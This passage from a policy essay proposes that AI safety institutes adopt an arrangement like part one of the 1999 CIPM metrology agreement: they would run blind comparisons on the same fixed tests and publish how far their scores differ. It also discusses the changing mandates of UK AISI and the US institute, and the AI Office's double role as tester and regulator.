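The institutes may not last in their present form. UK AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, and the American institute now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the Network as frayed because the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. That description may be too strong for late 2026, since the United States is still a member and the Network based its July guidance partly on a NIST document. But the United States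 did not take part in the 2025 agent exercise, and an institute that stops taking part in comparisons soon lacks current evidence for its claims.

### An arrangement that binds only the institutes

The 1999 arrangement avoided many legal problems by leaving regulators free to refuse a certificate. CIPM invited directors to initial a draft in February 1998 and to sign the final text in October 1999, at first for four years. Directors could also sign only part one, which covers degrees of equivalence but not certificates.

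AI institutes could start with an equivalent of part one of the CIPM arrangement. They would run the same fixed tests under blind rules, publish the differences between their scores, and accept those differences as correct. Nobody would have to accept another institute's report on a new model. A regulator who read UK AISI's 30 % result could look up how far its scores on similar tests had differed from those of other institutes, then decide whether to run a second test. Developers would gain no right to skip a test, but they could show a sceptical regulator evidence that the institute that first tested their model tests well. The CIPM arrangement leaves signatories free to make further recognition agreements with each other. If an AI arrangement did the same, Britain and Canada, for example, could go further on sensitive tests.

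This form suits UK AISI better than the AI Office, which is both tester and regulator. If the AI Office signed, companies might argue that the EU's enforcer had accepted a foreign institute's results, even if the text excluded any legal effect. The European Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. If it placed this capacity in a separate body, that body could sign while the AI Office kept its freedom to decide.
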